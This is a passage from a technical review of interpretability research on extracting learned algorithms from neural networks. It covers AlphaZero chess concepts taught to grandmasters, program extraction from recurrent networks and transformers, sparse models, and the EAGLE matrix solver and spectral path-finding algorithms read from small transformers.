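such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one after every move. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero, which keeps irrelevant activity out of the concept. As written, the conditions also allow v = 0, so a working version needs to require some positive gap between the lines. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off after the first or second move,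 which rules out more vectors.

A vector found this way might fit only one position, so the researchers searched for other positions whose preferred and worse lines met the same conditions. They call these positions *prototypes* of the concept. Each can serve as a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

Like a successful probe, a vector that separates the two kinds of line could reflect something merely correlated with AlphaZero's reason for choosing between them. The method also assumes that one concept explains each plan, although a plan may combine several.

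### Choosing concepts that are new and teachable

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of it with ratings 75 points apart chose different moves. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

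For the remaining concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. Training on prototypes also improved the student's performance on random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, as well as examples of a particular concept.

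The second filter measured novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. The score is objective but measures novelty only indirectly, because a concept could be easier to build from AlphaZero's games if AlphaZero uses it more often, even if strong players know it well. There is some separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In the last of the main layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

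### The test with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

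| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(Schut and colleagues list the last gain as 6 points, but the two fractions differ by 9.) Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

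The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the results for individual concepts vary too much for the standard error to be that small. Any whole-number changes that fit these counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero.

A larger problem is that the experiment had no control group. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles between the two tests, much as the student network was trained on random positions for comparison. Without one, the study can't rule out that the grandmasters improved by practicing this kind of puzzle, or by learning that the answer is usually a surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already look for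 unobvious moves. The study, which they call a proof of concept, also did not test whether the players remembered the ideas later or used them in games.

### What the grandmasters received

The players studied AlphaZero's ideas through example positions with good continuations. The method doesn't describe concepts in words, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing. White stands better after this sacrifice if the black pawn is on h6, but is lost otherwise.

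In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards, and called the pawn sacrifice "not natural".

These ideas are strategic because the sacrifices bring long-term advantages instead of immediate ones, but it is hard to say what the ideas have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, and often improves the placement of the player's own pieces, though they admit that this description may be incomplete. They also linked the concept's vector to vectors for known concepts and found connections with space and with recapturing pieces, but a player could not choose a move from such a description.

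By the standards used for the other networks, the researchers recovered features but not the procedure AlphaZero uses to determine when an idea applies. Grandmasters already knew how to provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen, so any novelty lies in combining these ideas in positions where players don't normally consider them. If the gains are real, the grandmasters learned to find some moves unaided that they would previously have missed. That would come closer to a new capability than anything recovered from Leela, although anyone with a strong chess engine could already look up the moves.

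### Learning from play alone

People can also learn from a superhuman program without anyone examining its network. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 against alternatives. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation.

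Other changes in those years could have contributed. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study with a useful comparison group: Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, but players with access did. The same article cites research by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with larger gains among younger players.

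*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is compatible with the larger changes in the other results, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of each game, and players may have improved mainly in later ones.

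The Go studies provide stronger evidence than the experiment with four grandmasters that people learned something, but they show less about what people learned. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, identified a set of positions that share a direction in the network. To show that choosing puzzles this way helps people learn, researchers would have to compare these puzzles with others chosen from AlphaZero's games without analyzing its activations. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the student network but not for people.

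*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2026) tested whether people could learn a machine's strategy by watching it, in a controlled experiment with 1,155 people. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy within five minutes, but only one of 600 people in the all-human groups did.

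Other groups began with five people and three copies of the program. Later generations were all people, each of whom watched a player from the previous generation. In nine of these 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the fifth and last generation. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of participants also described the strategy in writing, although they had seen only moves. People can therefore infer a rule from examples, at least when the rule is as short as "take losses early". The two chess puzzles above can't be summarized that simply.

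### Attempts at explicit rules

Some researchers start with a readable form and look for rules that fit it. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) expresses a tactic as a logical rule that recognises a pattern and suggests moves. For example, the rule for a fork recognises when a piece can move to a square from which it attacks both the opponent's king and another piece, and suggests that move.

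Krishnan and Martens tested seven rules from PAL, a 1992 system that learned chess patterns from labelled examples, on 325,830 positions from online games. They measured how much worse each rule's suggested moves were than an engine's best moves. Five of the seven rules did better than random legal moves when evaluated with Maia, a network trained to play like a human beginner, but all seven did worse than random moves when evaluated with Stockfish. The rules look only one move ahead, and none was extracted from a superhuman network. Krishnan and Martens had not yet tested whether people could learn from them.

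*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) extends this approach from tactics to strategies and trains a transformer to write strategies as programs. Its learned chess strategies approximate a human beginner better than a random baseline does, but a beginner plays far below AlphaZero's level.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports interpretable features on a larger scale in Maia-3, a newer version of Maia. Maia-3 predicts which move a player of a given rating will make, with 57.1% accuracy. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 8,192 features on the model. Many features respond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins, and each activation belongs to a particular square, which makes it easier to interpret. The researchers call these results preliminary.

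A fork feature shows that the network has detected a fork, but a rule would also have to specify when to play it. Because Maia-3 imitates people, its features are also more likely to describe how people already play than to reveal unfamiliar strategy. They could still help a teacher identify which patterns players at a certain level tend to miss. The version of Leela that uses the same design would be a better place to look for unfamiliar strategy. Monroe and colleagues found it to be more than 100 rating points stronger than one with an older type of network.

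## Translating trained networks into programs automatically

In most of the cases so far, people worked out by hand what a network was doing. Some researchers instead try to convert a trained network into a program with as little human interpretation as possible. If the program is faithful to the network, it is a recovered algorithm in the full sense. These methods have worked on small networks trained for a single, well-defined task.

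### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each symbol. A finite-state machine also updates its state after each symbol, but it has only a finite list of possible states. For example, a machine that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1.

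In 1996 Omlin and Giles extracted such machines by dividing the range of each hidden-state value into equal intervals and treating every combination of intervals as a state. With two intervals per value, the eight values in their networks give 256 combinations, and a hundred values would give about 10³⁰.

Other researchers grouped similar hidden states into clusters. They assumed that a trained network's hidden states tend to form groups matching the states of the smallest machine for the task, an assumption that *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis. In practice, the same symbol sometimes leads from one cluster to two different clusters, and the researchers have to resolve the conflict.

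In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted a finite-state machine without choosing the number of states in advance. They used L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a machine by querying a teacher, with the network as the teacher. L\* queries how the network classifies particular strings and then proposes a machine. The method compares this machine with a rough map of the network's hidden states, which starts as a single region. If the two disagree about a string, the network's classification of that string shows which is wrong. If the machine is wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the map gains one more region.

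Some of the networks had classified every training and test string correctly, but the extraction found other strings that they got wrong, so they had not learned the intended rule. The method cannot guarantee that the extracted machine agrees with the network on every string, and for some networks Weiss and colleagues had to stop it early because the machine kept growing.

### From hidden states to Python

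In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) translated trained recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), first searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly.

The weights of such a network usually look random even if its algorithm is simple. One reason is that stretching or rotating the hidden state makes no difference to the output if the later weights undo the change. MIPS uses this freedom to find a simpler version of the same network, then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step mixed five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. (The next section covers a matrix solver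 that researchers also extracted by simplifying weights.)

MIPS then looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are discrete, MIPS can tabulate how each one changes with each input and search for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

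In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. Its main loop amounts to this, where s and t are the next digits of the two numbers:

```
output = 1 if carry + s + t is odd, otherwise 0
carry  = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, otherwise 0
```

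This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard method in computing. Michaud and colleagues also used a program-checking tool to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still fail on numbers longer than those they tested.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 MIPS failed to extract the program from the network. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 tasks from examples but failed 13 of those that MIPS solved.

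Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly, although a person could still see the pattern. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuous values that did not fall into separate states. The number of possible labelings to search also grows very quickly, from 24 for two bits to about 20 trillion for four.

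### Rewriting a transformer in RASP

Transformers have no single hidden state to turn into a list of states. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a version of it called D-RASP. A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and has four main operations:

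| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores pairs of positions | Queries and keys |
| Aggregate | Averages a variable over the positions so far, weighted by the scores | Attention output |
| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position separately | MLP |
| Project | Turns a variable into scores for the next token | Output weights |

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum, which starts with a token term and a position term. Each attention score therefore splits into four comparisons of query and key: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The attention head can carry either term to a new position, which creates two new variables.

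Huang and colleagues proved that repeating this for every layer gives a program with exactly the same output as the transformer. The proof assumes that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream.

The exact program is far too long to read, because every head makes a new copy of every variable that already exists. If each MLP is also split into separate functions of single variables, the number doubles again. For a network with H heads in each of L layers, this gives

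number of variables = 2 × (2(H + 1))ᴸ

With four heads, there are 20 variables after one layer and 20,000 after four. Most lines of the program compare pairs of variables, so its length grows even faster, from 56 lines for the one-layer network to 16,201,616 for the four-layer one.

### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a switch for each connection, penalizing every connection that stays on and any change in the network's predictions. They begin with whole connections between heads and MLPs and split only those that stay on, so they never write out the full program's millions of lines. They then try to replace the remaining functions and weights with standard operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query".

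The one-layer and four-layer networks above had both learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Their programs shrank to the same three lines, which in plain words are:

```
counts     = average of the tokens so far, with equal weights
scores     = counts
prediction = letter with the highest score
```

Another network had learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Its program, slightly simplified, is:

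```
previous   = token one position back
match      = positions where previous equals the current token
next       = token at the matching position
prediction = next, or "end" if there is no match
```

If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just copied 23, it outputs 6. This is the induction head again, but found without a person reading the weights.

The process is only partly automatic. Library operations replaced 34% of the select operations in the recovered programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP functions. The rest are tables of weights or examples of inputs and outputs, and a person has to work out what they do. In the sorting program, for example, the table shows that each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself.

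### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, where a match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They chose the threshold by common sense. The average match was 95%, but two of the published programs fall below the threshold, to 80% and 86%, after the final step, which substitutes library operations.

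They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network *length-generalises* if it still does well on the longer ones. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

| Tasks | Network generalised | Program recovered | Network did not generalise | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
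| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The link between generalising and yielding a program is strong but not perfect. The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. On one copying task, all ten generalised, but only seven yielded programs. On another task, none met the 90% standard for generalising, but two yielded programs.

In the same experiment, all ten separately trained networks that found the most frequent letter yielded the same program, although pruning left seven different circuits. The program does not record which head or layer does each step. Even with this agreement, another program might fit equally well, which is the identifiability problem that arose with modular addition.

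### When no program comes out

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably contains no short program, so the failure to extract one reflects a property of the network. This is convincing for some tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. Their best network for this task was right on 94% of strings of the training lengths but only 63% of the longest strings. It had not learned the rule, so there was no correct program to recover. MIPS did recover a program for a version of this task from a recurrent network that had learned it.

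The method itself is the more likely problem for most of the five languages where the network generalised but the method recovered no program. One of these languages has a simple rule, that no string contains three 0s in a row, and the network handled every length perfectly. The method also recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not 3. In all five cases, the network depended on layer normalisation in a way that a linear operation could not reproduce.

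One of the five languages may have a different explanation. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that a closely related version of RASP cannot express this language. The network may have scored perfectly only because the test strings were too easy.

Networks that do not generalise are harder to interpret because the program must also match their erratic behaviour on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest ones, and required the program to match them only on short inputs. Layer normalisation was then no longer an obstacle for three of the networks, but it remained one for the other three. Those three may use complicated methods, or the translation may be unable to capture what they do.

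Researchers could separate these explanations by counting how often the method misses a program they know is there. Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformers, could supply the test cases. But these transformers are built to mirror RASP, so they would probably be easier to translate than trained networks.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this.

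### Circuits with guarantees

Even a 95% match comes from a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs. For every input z within a set distance of chosen examples, they require

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference they allow. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to existing software that proves limits on a network's outputs. They can also prove that the circuit still works when the parts outside it take any values they could have over a range of inputs, whereas ordinary ablation and patching test only particular values.

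Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on image-recognition networks. Each circuit it found came with a proof that it would still agree with the network after tiny changes to the input, which could make circuits found by sampling stop agreeing.

They also distinguish several meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Suppose a network outputs y, and a circuit computes it as the exclusive or of three parts, y, x and x. (Exclusive or gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.) The two x's cancel. Removing any one part gives the wrong answer, so the circuit looks minimal, but removing both x's leaves y, which is correct. Removing parts one at a time can therefore leave unnecessary parts in a circuit.

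These proofs establish where a circuit agrees with the network, but not what the circuit computes, so a person or another method still has to turn it into a program. Wu and colleagues' guarantees for permutation networks went further in this respect because they started from an explanation of the algorithm.

### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and kept most of the weights at zero by zeroing all but the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

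They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Fixing each part of the model outside a circuit at its average activity preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely reduced it.

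The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a string has opened, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, much as the program for the most frequent letter averages tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

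Reading each circuit still took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had chosen three that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, a far larger share than in ordinary models. This could make automatic translation easier.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect to train a leading model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model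 and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. These preliminary results show that the two models share a signal, but not necessarily a whole algorithm.

### Familiar programs

The main programs these methods recovered are rediscoveries. Engineers already used the ripple-carry adder, and researchers had already proposed that transformers copy with induction heads, find majorities by averaging and check brackets by counting them. This is partly because the researchers who tested these methods chose tasks that people know how to solve, which lets them check the results.

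Michaud and colleagues point out that MIPS learns from examples alone, without human-written code, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody knows. Huang and colleagues' method could too, but its library contains only operations that people thought to include. An operation outside the library would appear in the program as a table of weights, and someone would still have to work out what it does.

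## A matrix solver and a path-finding method read from small transformers

The automatic methods mostly recovered familiar programs, but in 2025 two groups presented the algorithms their transformers had learned as discoveries. The tasks, completing a matrix and finding the shortest path through a graph, were well understood. Each group worked out its transformer's algorithm by hand and described it in enough detail for others to run it without the transformer.

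### Filling in a missing block

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained small transformers to complete matrices. They divided each matrix into four blocks and hid D:

```
A  C
B  D
```

They built the matrices so that the same combination of rows, given by a matrix W, turns A into B and C into D, so B = WA and D = WC. If every block is a single number, with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 5, then W is 3 and the missing number D is 15. Linear regression is the special case where the columns of A are the inputs of known examples, B contains their outputs, and C is a new input whose output D the network has to predict.

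In training, A was 18 by 18, with two extra rows below and two extra columns beside it. The transformers had no MLPs and used linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into proportions that sum to 1. Each layer therefore only multiplies and adds matrices, so anyone who understands its weights can use ordinary algebra to work out what it does.

### From weights to an update rule

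Lutz and colleagues began with eight attention heads in each layer and found that they could remove seven with little effect on the error. The weights of the remaining head affect the output only through two products, one of the query and key weights and one of the value and output weights. The researchers set the small entries in these products to zero, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and checked that the network still performed as well. Both products were nearly diagonal, so three numbers were enough to describe a layer.

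Putting the simplified weights into the formula for attention gives an update that the researchers call EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation):

(A, B) ← (A − ηρAAᵀA, B − ηρBAᵀA)
(C, D) ← (C − γρAAᵀC, D + γρBAᵀC)

D starts at zero, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The constants η and γ set the size of the steps, and ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector. (The published algorithm has a minus sign in the update for D, but the researchers' proof uses the plus sign shown here, which gives the right answer.)

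The second line moves the answer from C into D. It removes part of C and, because B = WA, adds W times that part to D. The sum D + WC therefore keeps its starting value, which is the missing block, so D equals the missing block once C reaches zero.

### Why the first line helps

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Suppose that A has two, 1 in a strong direction and 0.1 in a weak one, and that γ is 1. The first use of the second line removes all of C in the strong direction but only 1% of it in the weak one. Repeating the second line alone is ordinary gradient descent, which improves an estimate by small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It would take about 2,060 steps to reduce C in the weak direction to a billionth of its original size.

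The first line makes the singular values more equal. It changes each singular value σ to

σ(1 − ησ²/σ²ₘₐₓ)

With η at 1/3, the largest singular value shrinks by a third, while one that is ten times smaller hardly changes. If r is the smaller value divided by the larger, each update replaces r with r(3 − r²)/2:

| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.100 | 0.223 | 0.475 | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.999996 |

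At first, r grows by about half with each update. Once r is near 1, each update roughly squares the remaining gap, so the number of correct digits about doubles. The second line then removes almost all of C in both directions at once. After ten updates with both lines, less than a billionth of C remains in the weak direction.

### How well EAGLE matches the network

Lutz and colleagues compared the network's activations at every layer with the values that EAGLE computes. Averaged over ten training runs, the squared difference per entry was never more than about 0.0005. The network's own squared error on the missing block was about 0.001, so EAGLE's values are closer to the activations than the network's predictions are to the correct entries. The researchers also replaced the weights with simplified ones and the network still worked, so the evidence is more than a correlation.

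The network's weights are fixed, so it cannot calculate ρ for each new matrix as EAGLE does. Instead, each layer uses a single value that suits the largest matrices in a typical training batch. The researchers think this is why the training error occasionally jumped when A was unusually large. The extracted algorithm should be more reliable than the network for such matrices.

They found the same update under two other conditions. In one, they divided A and B among several simulated machines, each with its own attention head. Each machine updated its own part of A and B and shared only its updates to C and D, although training did not penalise sharing more. In the other, they limited the size of the attention matrices, and the network compressed A with what looked like a random projection before applying the update.

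### Fewer steps at a higher price

The *condition number* κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. Lutz and colleagues proved that, to get the error below ε, EAGLE needs a number of steps that grows only as

log κ + log log(1/ε)

The proof sets η to 1/3 and γ to 1, whereas the network's values were about 1 and 1.9. Its guarantee therefore applies to a simplified version of the method, not to the network.

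The researchers report that the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number κ for conjugate gradient, a standard method from 1952, and to κ² for gradient descent. At κ = 10,000, EAGLE needed about 100 times fewer steps than conjugate gradient.

However, each EAGLE step takes much more computation. Conjugate gradient multiplies a matrix by a few vectors, which takes roughly 240², or 58,000, multiplications per vector for the 240-by-240 matrices in most of these tests. EAGLE multiplies whole matrices together, which takes roughly 240³, or 14 million. By this rough count, each EAGLE step takes over 100 times as much computation, which cancels the saving from needing fewer steps. A direct solver can also solve the whole problem with about as much computation as one EAGLE step, to within a constant factor. Computers handle large matrix multiplications efficiently, so EAGLE can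 compare better on running time than on these counts, but it has no clear advantage when all the data is on one machine.

The case for EAGLE is stronger when several machines hold the data and can exchange only short messages. Conjugate gradient and direct solvers would require the machines to share too much, so the main alternative is gradient descent, which took 10 to 100 times as many rounds of communication as EAGLE in the researchers' tests.

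### The same update under another name

Much of EAGLE was already known. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand weights that make one layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. They then trained such a layer and, after correcting for scale, found essentially the same weights. Averaging the trained and handmade weights gave a network that performed just as well.

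Deeper networks did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them by also multiplying the inputs by I − γXXᵀ at every step, where X contains the inputs and I is the identity matrix. They called this method GD++. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that it is the same update as EAGLE when D is a single number.

In 2024, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ can solve a regression problem in a number of steps that grows as log κ + log log(1/ε). Lutz and colleagues later proved the same rate for EAGLE.

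Lutz and colleagues give two reasons for the new name. Nobody told the network that a matrix W existed, so they think it misleading to describe the network as improving an estimate of W by gradient descent. They also argue that the update is closer to the Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical method for inverting matrices that dates from 1933. If A is rescaled after every step so that its largest singular value is 1, the first line with η at 1/3 becomes

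A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

This is exactly a Newton–Schulz iteration, and the formula for r above comes from it. The comparison makes the algorithm easier to understand but weakens the claim that it is new.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier given evidence that transformers use something of this kind. It found that predictions from successive layers closely matched successive stages of the iterative Newton method, with each middle layer equivalent to about three iterations. This evidence comes from the model's predictions, whereas Lutz and colleagues derived their update from the weights.

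Lutz and colleagues added a version for missing blocks of any size, along with the distributed and compressed versions. The distributed version is the strongest candidate for a new way to solve a task that already had a solution.

### Regression with unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues also claimed a new method, for regression problems in which the noise level varies from one prompt to the next. The standard solution, *ridge regression*, shrinks its estimate towards zero. It should shrink the estimate more when there is more noise, so it requires a known or estimated noise level.

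Each prompt contained 20 examples with ten input numbers each. The researchers restricted the weights so that four numbers described each layer, which usually reduced accuracy only slightly. GD++ uses two of the four. The third scales down the outputs according to their overall size, which tends to increase with noise. The fourth shortens the gradient step when the examples fit a linear relationship poorly.

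With five or more layers, these networks matched or beat a ridge regression that estimated the noise and had two other settings tuned to the problem. A conventional iterative ridge regression with estimated noise took about 100 steps to converge, while the networks had at most seven layers.

Vladymyrov and colleagues describe the method as novel. Its ingredients, such as shrinking an estimate and taking smaller steps when the data is noisy, are familiar, but the combination may be new. A person could run a seven-layer version using a list of 28 numbers. The researchers give no formula for these numbers, so anyone whose data has a different range of noise might have to train another network to get them.

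### Shortest paths and the line graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find a shortest path between two nodes in graphs with up to ten nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the model produced the path one node at a time. Models needed at least two layers to learn the task. The test graphs had not appeared in training.

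They looked for signs of the step-by-step bookkeeping that textbook methods use and found none. They propose that the model gives each edge a position in space, so that edges close together in the graph are also close in that space, and then moves towards the target. They call their version of this procedure *spectral line navigation*.

It starts from the *line graph*, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if the corresponding edges meet. It then computes the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1s on its diagonal and a negative entry wherever two edges meet. Multiplying an eigenvector by this matrix only scales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so their entries can serve as coordinates for the edges, called the *spectral embedding*.

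At each step, the procedure compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target. It finds the closest pair and follows that pair's edge out of the current node.

Take a pentagon with nodes 1 to 5, and suppose the task is to get from 1 to 3. The line graph is also a pentagon, and the first two eigenvectors place its edges at equal distances around a circle:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–1 |
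|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The edges at node 1 are 1–2 and 5–1, and those at the target, node 3, are 2–3 and 3–4. The closest pair is 1–2 and 2–3, which are 1.18 apart, while the other three pairs are each 1.90 apart. The procedure therefore takes the shortest path, moving to node 2 and then to node 3. With the first coordinate alone, 5–1 and 2–3 would be in the same place, and the procedure would start toward node 5, which is the longer way.

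### Does the network use this method?

Cohen and colleagues have two main pieces of evidence. First, some attention heads in the second layer attend mostly to edges that contain the current node, and others to edges that contain the target, which are the edges the procedure compares. Second, in a model with four heads, the distances between the model's vectors for different edges after the first layer had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding.

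All this evidence is correlational, because Cohen and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the activations. Any set of vectors that placed neighbouring edges close together would probably correlate with the spectral embedding, even if the network computed nothing like eigenvectors. A causal test could replace one edge's vector with that of an edge elsewhere in the graph and check whether the model changes its route as the procedure predicts.

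They did make one prediction about training, which was that representing the whole Laplacian would require vectors with more entries than the graph has edges. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges. Models with 64-entry vectors learned the task, but those with 32-entry vectors learned it only when the researchers limited the graphs to 25 edges or fewer. The prediction held, but many other methods might well require larger vectors for larger graphs too.

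On the test set, spectral line navigation found a shortest path 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the network. These similar scores are weak evidence that the network and the procedure work in the same way, because any two methods that nearly always succeed will have similar scores. An exact algorithm, for example, would score 100%, which is also close to the network's score. Comparing the graphs on which the network and the procedure fail would be more informative.

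The 99.32% may also overstate the procedure's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, and for the others the researchers added eigenvectors until the procedure worked. They give no rule for choosing the number in advance, so someone who did not already know the shortest path could not tell when to stop. Any fixed rule would do no better than 99.32% and would probably do worse.

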